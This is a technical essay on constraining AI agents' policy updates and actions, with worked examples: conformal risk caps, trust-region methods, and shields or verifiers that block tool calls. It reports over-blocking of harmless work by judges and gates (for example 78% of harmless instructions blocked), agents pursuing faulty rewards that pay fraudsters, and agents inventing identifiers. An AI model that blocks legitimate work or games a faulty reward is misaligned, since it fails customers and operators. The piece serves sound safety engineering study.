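Suppose an aggressive candidate policy refunds 95% of new claims at once, asks for a photograph in 4% of cases and refuses 1%. The harm is 1 for paying a false claim and 0 otherwise, and the shop accepts an average harm of 5%. In one day's log of 2,000 claims, the old policy paid 77 false claims among 1,400 immediate refunds and 4 among 400 requests for a photograph.

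| Cap β | Refund at once | Ask for a photograph | Refuse | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (old policy) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 4.10% |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 4.31% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.97% |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5.25% |
| No cap (candidate) | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 5.33% |

To estimate the harm at each cap, the algorithm weights every logged claim by the capped policy's importance ratio. It also adds one imaginary claim with the largest possible weight and the worst possible harm, to allow for the next customer, whose claim is unknown. At β = 0.5, immediate refunds have a weight of 1.25, requests for a photograph 0.5 and refusals 0.25. The estimated harm is (77 × 1.25 + 4 × 0.5 + 1.25) / (2,000 + 1.25) = 4.97%.

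The search starts at the lowest cap and stops at the first one whose estimate exceeds α. Here the cap of 1 fails, so the search returns 0.5. Harm need not rise steadily with the cap, so a higher cap might pass by luck, but the search stops before testing it.

Rejection sampling enforces the cap when the model acts. The candidate drafts an action, and the system accepts it with probability β times the old policy's probability of that action divided by the candidate's, or always if that number exceeds 1. If the system rejects the draft, the candidate drafts again. With β = 0.5, the system accepts 37% of drafted immediate refunds and all drafts of other actions, and the candidate produces an average of 2.5 drafts per claim. The customer sees only the accepted draft.

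None of this requires retraining, and the shop can change α while keeping the same two policies. The policies can be one network with two different prompts, so the method also works for updates that change only the prompt. But the system must compute both policies' probabilities for each draft. The cap is also zero for any action the old policy never takes, so a new tool would remain unused until the old policy had some chance of calling it.

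### What "risk at most α" promises

The theorem bounds the expected harm by

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the worst possible harm in one case and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one logged case is replaced by another. If such a swap changes the cap by 1% on average, the shop's bound is 5% + 0.95 × 1%, or 5.95%. The extra term is the price of using the same log to choose the cap and to estimate the harm. The theorem also assumes exact weights. With several past policies these take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

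The bound is an average over customers and over possible logs. A method that produced 3% harm from half of all logs and 7% from the other half would satisfy a 5% limit, but the shop has only one log and might get the 7% policy. The confidence tests on logged data instead guarantee that the chosen policy itself meets the limit with, for example, 95% probability. The average also does not protect each group of customers, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is less informative about individual decisions.

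Like the tests on logged data, the method assumes that the mix of incoming situations stays the same, so harm may exceed the limit once fraudsters adapt to the new policy. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur.

### How far the experiments go

The medical experiment is the closest to a chatbot, but it tests a related method rather than the cap. This method chooses a confidence threshold and deletes claims below it from a model's answers. The data were GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to several thousand health questions, split into single claims. The same model had checked these claims against reference answers. For targets between 0.5% and 10%, the method kept the average share of false claims at or below the target. It also retained at least as many true claims as two earlier methods, and often many more. These results support filtering a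 fixed model's answers, but they aren't evidence for controlling a changed policy.

The other two experiments do use the cap. In active learning, a model chooses which examples to have labelled next, and here it gave priority to those with the most uncertain predictions. Prinster and colleagues used data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending, and marked unusual records as more likely to be unsafe. The capped policy kept unsafe choices within a 20% limit over ten rounds while its prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without the cap.

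In a biomolecular design experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial test function that imitates protein engineering. Without a cap on the share of invalid sequences, that share soon rose above 80%. The cap kept it near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. An invalid sequence in this test wastes only one evaluation, but a shop could not tolerate errors in 60% of its payments. The experiment provides little evidence about stricter limits, such as 1% or 5%.

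### What multi-turn tool use would need

Baseline bootstrapping accounts for how an action changes later situations, but it needs situations that recur. Conformal policy control works with free text, but the form described here treats each action as a separate case. An agent that exchanges ten messages with a customer and calls the payment system along the way needs a method that can handle free text and account for how each action changes later situations.

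One approach is to treat the whole conversation as a single action. Given the conversation so far, the customer's replies have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel out of the importance ratio and leave the product of the agent's own ratios. With 2,000 logged conversations and α = 5%, the imaginary worst case alone uses up the entire allowance if its weight exceeds about 105. A conversation in which the agent writes 49 tokens, each 10% more likely than under the old policy, already has a higher weight than that. Rejection sampling would also have to discard complete conversations, and by then the agent may have paid a refund.

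The alternative is to cap each turn, so that the system can reject a message or tool call before it takes effect. But the first turn changes what the agent faces at the second, so the theorem's assumption of an unchanged mix of situations no longer holds after the first turn. For example, if the new policy asks for order numbers less often, it must decide more refunds without one, and the log contains few such cases.

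Capping the total variation distance at every turn would limit this effect. If the capped and old policies can be paired to agree on 99% of choices in every situation, they agree throughout a ten-turn conversation at least 90% of the time. In the worst case, all the remaining conversations end in harm, raising the risk by almost 10 percentage points. To keep that increase below 1 point, the policies would have to agree on about 99.9% of choices at each turn.

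The shop could make such small changes repeatedly, using the conversations from each capped policy to calibrate the next. Those conversations would include the later situations that the new behaviour creates. But the shop has to know which payments were wrong before it can calibrate again. If the finance department takes two weeks to identify false claims, the shop can make at most 26 small changes a year.

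## Trust regions: limiting how far each update moves the policy

Trust-region methods limit each training step, whereas conformal policy control restrains a candidate policy after training. They use data from the current policy to predict how well a changed policy would perform, and they keep the change small enough for the prediction to remain accurate. Researchers developed these methods for simulated robots and games, and much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models now uses a simplified version.

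### Mixing a little of the new policy into the old

These methods start from the advantage of an action, which is the expected return if the agent takes the action now and then follows the old policy, minus the expected return if it follows the old policy throughout. For example, if the expected return partway through a conversation about a late parcel is 0.70 under the old policy, and offering a replacement now would raise it to 0.75, the offer has an advantage of 0.05.

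A greedy update switches to the action with the highest estimated advantage in every situation. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this can lower the return. An advantage assumes that the old policy takes over after one action. A greedy policy that acts at every turn reaches situations the old policy rarely met, and its choices there may be bad. Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, adopts only a fraction α of the greedy policy:

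new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy

At each decision, the agent follows the greedy policy with probability α. Kakade and Langford proved that

gain in return ≥ α / (1 − γ) × ( A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) )

Here A is the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions in the situations the old policy reaches, ε is the largest absolute value of their average advantage in any single situation, and γ is the discount factor.

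For small α, the predicted gain is proportional to α and the possible loss to α², so halving α halves the gain but cuts the possible loss to about a quarter. The loss scales with α² because, to do worse than predicted, the agent must depart from the old policy twice, first to reach an unfamiliar situation and then to act badly in it.

Suppose γ is 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten steps, A is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. Switching completely to the greedy policy could lower the return by 1.7. The formula rules out a loss only if α is at most 0.0058, which means the greedy policy makes at most about one decision in 170. At α = 0.0025, the guaranteed gain is 0.00014.

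The guarantee also requires trial runs that start in situations the developer chooses, because the algorithm estimates A from them. A simulator allows that, but a live shop can't put a customer back in the middle of an argument. Moreover, the guaranteed improvement is in the average return over those chosen starting points. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update cannot in general also improve the return from naturally occurring starting points.

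### From mixtures to neural networks

A mixture is awkward to run because after 100 updates it contains 101 policies. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any two policies, which made it applicable to a single neural network. The derivation has five steps:

1. The new policy's return equals the old return plus the advantages of the new policy's actions, added up over the situations that the new policy visits. This is exact, but nobody can list those situations before running the new policy.
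2. The situations that the old policy visited are in the log. Using them instead gives a predicted return, L. For very small changes, L and the true return change at the same rate.
3. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any situation. Their choices can then be paired so that they agree with probability at least 1 − α at every step, and the argument about two departures works as before. The prediction is wrong by at most 4εγα² / (1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest advantage of any single action, again ignoring its sign.
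4. The square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence. Therefore, true return ≥ L − C × (largest KL divergence in any situation), with C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)².
5. If the policy doesn't change, the right-hand side equals the old return. The policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore has a true return at least as high as the old one.

The penalty permits only tiny updates because C is so large. With γ = 0.99 and advantages of up to 1, C is 39,600, so a predicted gain of 0.01 justifies a KL divergence of at most 0.00000025. Schulman and colleagues' practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), replaces this penalty with a fixed cap, δ, on the KL divergence. The cap applies to the average over the logged situations because checking every situation is impractical. The proof doesn't cover TRPO, but in their experiments the return usually rose from one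 update to the next, and capping the average worked about as well as capping the maximum.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that when the average KL divergence between the old and new policies is capped at δ, the return falls by at most √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average advantage of the new policy's actions in any situation. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 140. It rules out nothing if each step earns between 0 and 1, because the return then cannot exceed 100.

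### What clipping keeps and what it drops

TRPO must work out how the KL divergence depends on all the network's weights jointly, which is expensive for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a cheaper method, known as PPO. For each logged action with importance ratio r and estimated advantage A, the training objective counts the smaller of two numbers:

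r × A and clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A

The clip function limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the shop's immediate refunds, which have a probability of 0.70, turn out better than expected. The objective increases as that probability rises to 0.84, then stays flat. If the refunds turn out worse than expected, the objective increases as the probability falls to 0.56, then stays flat. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the clip has no effect, so training can correct the mistake.

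PPO keeps the predicted return L and the comparison with the policy that produced the data, but it drops the cap on the distance between the two policies, so it loses the guarantee. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Training with no limit averaged −0.39 because it did far worse than the random policy on one task.

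Clipping doesn't keep the ratios inside the clipping range either. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, despite an upper limit of 1.2. A clipped action stops contributing to the update, but updates from other actions still change the same network weights and can push its ratio further out. The conditions for this held in 25% to 45% of the samples they examined, depending on the task.

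Even when the ratio for the logged action stays in range, the probabilities of other actions can change a lot. Suppose the logged action is an immediate refund, and an update leaves its probability at 0.70 but cuts refusals from 0.10 to 0 and raises requests for a photograph to 0.30. The ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one is infinite. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) reports that TRPO kept the average KL divergence within its cap in a comparison with PPO, whose clipping is only an attempt to approximate such a cap.

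### A separate limit on cost

None of these methods distinguishes a harmful change from a harmless one of the same size. In constrained policy optimization (CPO), the developer measures harm with a separate cost, such as 1 for each false claim paid, and sets a limit on its expected total. Each update then maximizes the predicted return while keeping the predicted cost within that limit and the average KL divergence within δ. The KL limit keeps the predictions of return and cost reliable. If the policy is already over the cost limit and no step within δ would bring it back, the next update ignores the reward and only reduces the cost.

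Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. A method that gradually adjusts a penalty usually met the limit by the end but often broke it along the way. With a fixed penalty, results depended heavily on the penalty's weight. For a four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to huge costs, while at a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

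The guarantee is again much weaker than the results. After an update, the true cost can exceed the limit by up to √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is now measured in cost. If δ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, a limit of 0.05 false payments per request guarantees only a maximum of 1.32, even though a request can involve at most one. Achiam and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin, and in their experiments they increased the cost by the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

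CPO suits the refund shop better than a limit on distance alone, but it estimates costs from the current policy's latest actions. The shop learns about false claims two weeks later, so CPO would be controlling the cost with data from an older policy.

### The guarantee at 4,096 tokens

Training for language models generally doesn't discount later rewards, so 1 / (1 − γ) becomes infinite and the formulas above fail. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses versions that depend on the number of tokens, T. If the KL divergence at every token is at most δ, the classical bound on the prediction error is T(T − 1)δ. For an answer of 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, this bound is about 1,677, while the reward lies between 0 and 1.

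The classical bound is so large partly because it adds up the total variation distances of all earlier tokens. Li and colleagues add up KL divergences instead and convert the sum to total variation at the end. The conversion takes a square root, so the distance grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The resulting bound is

prediction error ≤ 4/3 × T^(3/2) × δ

which gives 35 in the same example. If the KL divergence over the whole answer is also at most 0.01, another of their bounds gives 8.2. Measuring total variation directly, with at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole answer, brings it down to 4.1. The paper describes its guarantees as non-vacuous, but an error of 4.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 still excludes nothing.

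For the T^(3/2) bound to fall below 1, δ must be less than about 0.0000029. To confirm that a predicted gain of 0.01 is real, δ must be 100 times smaller than that. Li and colleagues used a per-token limit of 0.05 in their training runs, about 17,000 times the first threshold.

Qi and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't depend on the worst token. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most four times the total variation distance summed over the tokens of an average answer. For answers of 4,096 tokens, the bound falls below 1 once the average distance per token is less than 0.00006. That threshold is also very small, but a developer can estimate the average distance from samples, which isn't possible for the maximum over all possible conversations.

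### Dropping whole answers

Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, which compares, at every token of an answer, the policy that generated the answer with the policy being trained. If the KL divergence between them exceeds the limit at any token, the method leaves the whole answer out of the update.

These two policies can differ even before any training, because one program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates. Tiny rounding differences between the programs add up over a long answer. In models that send each token through only some of their parts, a rounding difference can change which parts are used, and a token's probability can be 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. A shop should therefore run its acceptance tests on the program that will serve customers.

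Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition. PPO's clipping widened the gap between the two programs and lowered the score. Masking kept the gap small and the score rising with a limit of either 0.05 for the worst token or 0.001 for the average token. When these limits were doubled, masking worked only if both were applied together.

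Masking stabilizes training, but it doesn't supply the missing guarantee. The theorem assumes that the limit holds in every conversation the model could reach, so the assumption is false if masking removes even one answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend treating the share of accepted answers as a diagnostic that should stay above 70%. They also give a bound that doesn't need the assumption, but it subtracts the share of rejected answers from the predicted gain. At 30% rejections, the predicted gain would have to exceed 0.30 before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

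Masking is more likely to drop long answers. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit, masking removes 1% of 100-token answers but 34% of 4,096-token answers. In the shop, the agent would learn least from its longest and probably most difficult conversations. Masking also affects only what the agent learns from an answer, after the customer has already received it.

### Rare tokens, common tokens

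Total variation distance is half the average of |r − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO checks |r − 1| only for the one token that was sampled, so the permitted change in probability depends on how probable that token was. With a clip range of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.0001 can rise only to 0.00012 before clipping applies, while one at 0.99 can fall to 0.792, a change nearly 10,000 times as large. Clipping therefore doesn't prevent a drop from 0.99 to 0.80, which can turn an almost certain refusal into one that fails a fifth of the time.

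Widening the clipping range enough to help unlikely tokens effectively removes the upper limit on likely ones. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.08, which clipping allows to rise by only 0.016. Allowing a rise of 0.4 would require an upper limit of 6 on the ratio of new to old probability, and that limit would never restrict a token with a probability of 0.8. The paper's method calculates a separate range for each token from a single cap on the divergence between the old and new policies. It beat ordinary clipping on mathematics problems with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

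Qi and colleagues' DPPO method limits the absolute change in probability instead. With a limit of 0.1, for example, the first token could rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, but the second token's own result could not push its probability below 0.89. DPPO ignores a token only if its probability has already moved past the limit and the update would move it further. It usually checks only the token that the model wrote, so it can miss changes in the probabilities of other tokens. A version that also tracked the 20 most probable tokens performed about the same.

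The DPPO paper tested stability by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so stable training should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO did, but methods without a trust region collapsed, even though each training step was very small. DPPO also collapsed when it measured distance from the probabilities recalculated by the training program instead of those of the program that wrote the answers.

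The collapse was caused by at most 0.5% of the updates, those that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a bad result. Blocking only these updates stabilized training. In larger tests, on models with up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and reached higher AIME scores than GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

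A successor by some of the same researchers replaces the abrupt cut-off with a gradual one. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) multiply each token's contribution by 1 − (change in probability / limit). With a limit of 0.2, a token whose probability has moved by 0.1 gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose probability has moved by 0.3 gets a weight of −0.5, which pulls the probability back. They report more stable and efficient training across several model sizes.

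Letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more in each update has both benefits and risks for a shop. For example, a rare token might start a 5,000-dollar transfer once every five days. If clipping held exactly, one update could raise that token's probability by at most a fifth of its current value. A DPPO limit of 0.1 would allow one update to raise the rate to 200 transfers a day.

### Does staying close limit harm?

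A trust region limits how often harm occurs if it bounds the distance between policies over complete conversations. If two policies are within a total variation distance of 0.05 over complete conversations, no outcome can become more than 5 percentage points more likely. This limit doesn't guarantee improvement, but it is more informative than the bound of 4.1 that Li and colleagues calculate for the same distance. For the shop, it means at most 100 additional bad conversations a day. They would cost 4,000 dollars if each were a false refund of 40 dollars, but 500,000 dollars if each were a transfer of 5,000 dollars.

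The average distance between two policies can also be small even when behaviour changes completely in one kind of conversation. Li and colleagues prove this with an example in which the KL divergence is 1 in a context that occurs with probability p and 0 everywhere else. The average is then p, which approaches zero as the context becomes rarer, even though behaviour in that context changes just as much.

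Suppose one customer in 100,000 uses a certain phrase, and an update makes the agent refuse 1% of these customers' claims instead of 99%. The KL divergence for these customers is 4.5, but the average over all customers is only 0.000045. If the phrase spreads until a tenth of customers use it, the average becomes 0.45 without any further update. Capping the maximum divergence would prevent this in theory, but a developer can check only the conversations in the data. Recent methods still limit the average instead, as TRPO did. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states its guarantee for the worst prompt but limits the average over a batch.

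Language model training often adds a KL penalty against a fixed reference model. Unlike clipping, this penalty also limits the drift that builds up over many small updates. The BandPO paper describes the penalty as a way to keep the model's language coherent, a narrower aim than preventing harm.

The penalty can't correct a faulty reward. For a single decision, the best policy under a penalty of weight β gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(reward/β). Suppose the reference policy pays 10% of suspicious claims, and customer ratings make the reward for paying 1 higher than the reward for refusing. With β = 1, the trained policy pays 23% of these claims. With β = 0.5 it pays 45%, and with β = 2 it still pays 15%. A higher β reduces the damage, but it holds back useful changes just as strongly, because the formula applies equally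 to correct and mistaken rewards.

A better trust region can help an agent pursue a faulty reward. Qi and colleagues also trained two chatbots on scores from a reward model, and DPPO raised those scores faster and further than GRPO did. One of the chatbots then did very well on AlpacaEval, a separate automatic benchmark, so its higher scores probably reflected better answers. But if the shop's reward came from successful fraudsters, the same efficiency would help the agent learn to pay them.

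The shop should also measure the distance on conversations unrelated to the update. In Entesari and Fazlyab's experiment, ordinary training on partly harmful data made harmful answers to separate prompts much more common. If the shop measured KL divergence only on refund conversations, it would miss a similar change in how its agent handles, say, requests for other customers' addresses.

The same measurement works for text updates, which have no training step to clip. The shop can run logged conversations through the model with and without a new rule and compare the probabilities. If a rule for late parcels raises the probability of an immediate refund from 0.70 to 0.98 and leaves 0.01 for each alternative, the KL divergence is 0.59, compared with 0.033 for the candidate policy in the shop's first comparison.

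The strongest evidence for limiting each update is that, without a limit, PPO's robots and Qi and colleagues' language models collapsed, losing abilities they had or could have learned. A collapsed agent would fail nearly every customer at once. A limit is less useful once the agent has a harmful habit, because it also slows the repair. If the agent pays 99% of the claims that contain the fraudsters' phrase, and each update may change its behaviour on those claims by a KL divergence of at most 0.01, it takes about 20 updates to reduce that share to 1%. With one update a day, the shop would keep paying fraudsters for nearly three weeks, unless it could restore an earlier version without the fault.

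## Shields: blocking unsafe actions while the policy learns

A shield checks each action before it takes effect but, unlike a trust region, doesn't limit how the policy changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build a shield automatically from a safety rule and a rough model of how the environment can react.

The rule is a formula in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic so that a formula can describe a sequence of events. Any violation of the rule must happen at a definite moment, as with "no refund above 200 dollars before an employee approves it". The model of the agent's surroundings doesn't need probabilities, but it must include everything the surroundings might do. It can also include things they would never do.

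### The water tank, step by step

One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learning controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. In the model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, a closed one lets in nothing, and users draw between 0 and 1 litre a second.

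A program combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states, which track the water level and the recent valve settings. The controller chooses the valve setting. Its opponent chooses any inflow and outflow that the model allows, and tries to cause a violation. Working backwards from the violations, the program marks a state as lost if, whatever the controller does, the opponent can force a violation or reach a state already marked as lost. When the program finds no more lost states, the shield is complete. The shield permits an action only if it cannot lead to a lost state.

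Suppose the tank contains 95 litres and the valve is closed. Opening the valve breaks no rule immediately, but it must then stay open for three seconds. If 2 litres a second flow in while nobody draws water, the level rises to 97, 99 and then 101, which is too high. An alarm at 99 litres would come too late, because the valve could not yet close. From 93 litres, the same worst case ends at 99, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. It also blocks closing the valve below 4 litres, because the level can fall by 3 litres in three seconds without inflow.

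The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of permitted actions, or after it and replace any unsafe action with a safe one. The second arrangement works even with a policy that is already trained and does not account for the shield.

### A guarantee that survives every update

The shield permits at least one action in every state that is not lost, and every permitted action leads to another state that is not lost. A tank that starts in such a state therefore stays safe whatever the controller proposes. This argument does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee holds for an untrained policy, for the same policy after a thousand updates, and for one that a bad update has ruined. A confidence test, by contrast, certifies only one candidate policy, so the shop has to repeat it for each new candidate.

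The shield's guarantee holds only while the rule and the model are correct. If the pump can deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. The construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the shield guarantees nothing once such behaviour occurs. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but they consider it unavoidable because nobody can tell which actions are unsafe without knowing something about what those actions do.

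They tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shields for the tank, grid worlds and car each took at most two seconds to build. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. The tank controller found the best policy with or without a shield, but did so much faster with one. The paper shows this in learning curves and gives no figure for the speed-up.

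Learning is faster partly because each block provides extra information. When the shield replaces an action, the learner can update its estimates for both the proposed action and the executed one. If the agent ranks three actions and the shield blocks all three as unsafe, the learner can update four estimates at once, one for each blocked action and one for the action executed instead.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

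Blocking an action is simpler for a software agent than for a water tank controller. The water level keeps changing while the controller waits, so the shield has to plan ahead. When a payment system refuses a refund, the state usually stays the same. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses this difference to work out which rules a gate can enforce if it must decide whether to allow each irreversible call before it runs and never interfere with an agent that obeys the rule.

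Ray proves that a rule must meet two conditions for the gate to enforce it. Any violation must happen at a definite point, and the gate must be able to detect from past calls that the next call would be that point. "Pay no customer more than 200 dollars a day" meets both, because the gate only needs a running total for each customer. This rule would stop the series of five 199-dollar refunds that a limit on single refunds lets through. "A confirmation must eventually follow every payment" fails the first condition, because a late confirmation could always still arrive, and the gate cannot reverse the payment.

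The proof assumes that the gate can evaluate the rule without error. A rule such as "Never email personal data to an outsider" needs a judge, usually another language model, and setting the judge to miss fewer violations also makes it block more harmless actions. Ray had 23 judge models score 97 harmless instructions and 35 harmful ones. When the target was to miss at most 10% of violations, the judge Gemma-2-9B blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

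With a 5% target, the calibration method blocked everything, whichever judge it used, because the sample was too small. Each calibration used only 17 or 18 violations, and the method adds one imaginary miss, which by itself puts the miss rate above 5%. The judges also saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation, so a judge in a real shop would have more information.

### Checking tool calls against a manual

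*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the game construction to language models that follow company manuals. Under one manual, for business trips, the agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book a flight for less than 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and economy is full.

The researchers build the shield once per manual. One language model translates the manual into temporal formulas and limits on the agent's inputs to each tool call. A second writes test cases, and a third settles disagreements between the two. A program then turns the formulas into a game in which the opponent chooses the tools' results.

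During a task, the shield tracks the agent's calls through this game. If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, the shield blocks the call, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. It also stops the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, up to a preset number of calls. The shield can check a requirement to do something "eventually" because the task has an end.

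Anand and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent completes it correctly in all five attempts. On one benchmark, the shield raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 62% to 77% in company operations and from 34% to 61% in airline service. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate in retail rose only from 23% to 26%. On another benchmark's banking tasks, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B went from 0% to 76%.

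Suggesting a safe alternative matters as much as blocking an unsafe action. AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based system, blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs of one task but offered no alternative, and five runs ended without a flight booked.

MENTOR's guarantee is weaker than the tank's because language models supply both the rule and the facts that MENTOR checks. The translation of the rule into a formula can be wrong, and another model must turn free-text tool results into facts such as "at least 500 km". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Current models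 are much stronger, but a shield that enforces the wrong formula still gives false assurance.

### Checking what a command does

The effect of a call to refund 40 dollars is clear from the call itself, but the effects of a coding agent's command may not be, because one line can start a program that reads, copies and sends many files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the effects themselves. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, holds outgoing network requests, and records the program's calls to the operating system. It summarizes these calls as actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload" and compares them with a policy on allowed actions. If all of them are allowed, it makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

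The policy tracks where confidential data has gone. In the paper's example, an agent first uploads a harmless report, which the policy allows. The agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report. The policy allows this too, but marks the report as confidential. When the agent repeats the original upload command, Tether blocks it.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties for action sequences of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local machines. The proofs start from summarized actions, and the researchers relied on testing for the step that turns operating-system calls into those summaries.

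Researchers tested Tether on recorded runs from two coding benchmarks. It blocked all 344 harmful runs within its scope and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 91.6% of the harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave auto mode Tether's policy as text, those figures fell to 89.2% and 3.5%.

Tether's error rate could be higher on new tasks, because the researchers refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs. The scope also excludes runs that use databases or background programs, which Tether can block but not analyse in detail, and harm that depends on meaning, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues put the share of runs that require judging meaning at 28% in one benchmark and 22% in the other.

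### The price of blocking

General rules can stop a large share of legitimate work. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o against five rules, such as a requirement for approval before any payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in banking. The recordings contain no approvals, so the payment rule in effect forbade every payment. A replay shows what a shield would have stopped, but not how many tasks would have failed as a result.

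When harm is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most of a shield's blocks are mistakes. Suppose 20 of the shop's 2,000 daily requests would lead to a harmful action, and a shield with Tether's 4.7% false-alarm rate blocks all 20. It would also block about 93 of the 1,980 harmless requests, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated airline and retail service, with a verifier to block rule-breaking actions. The verifier stopped up to 94% of these actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. The survey by Dantas and colleagues highlights these results. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, not a formal shield. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through,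 though this happened in only 28 episodes.

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Of all tasks, completed within the rules | Completed, with verifier | Of all tasks, completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

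The agents almost never completed a task within the rules even without a verifier, and adding one never lowered the share, so blocking did not cause the low figure. Even at 94%, many tasks can still be unsafe, because a single violation makes a whole task unsafe. If an agent proposes ten violations and the verifier independently catches each with a probability of 94%, at least one gets through 46% of the time. In retail, most violations were customer or order identifiers that the model had made up, which a verifier that only reads text is poor at recognizing.

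The clearest drawback in this experiment was that agents with a verifier and a separate planning step used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as "Very Low" because it rests on one study.

Ray's live test provides better evidence that blocking can prevent useful work. In 949 episodes, a strict gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. Some of those five may be due to chance, but a block changes what the agent does next. Ray proves that we cannot in general use recordings of an agent without a gate to predict how well the gate will work, because two agents that behave identically until the first block can react to it differently.

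Blocking can also help an agent finish its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added small Python checks on tool arguments and database records, which improved both safety and task success. The blocked actions would have silently corrupted records and made the task impossible to complete. Agent-C, a system in the survey, replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one while the model is still writing it. With it, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%.

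### What the shop's shield cannot cover

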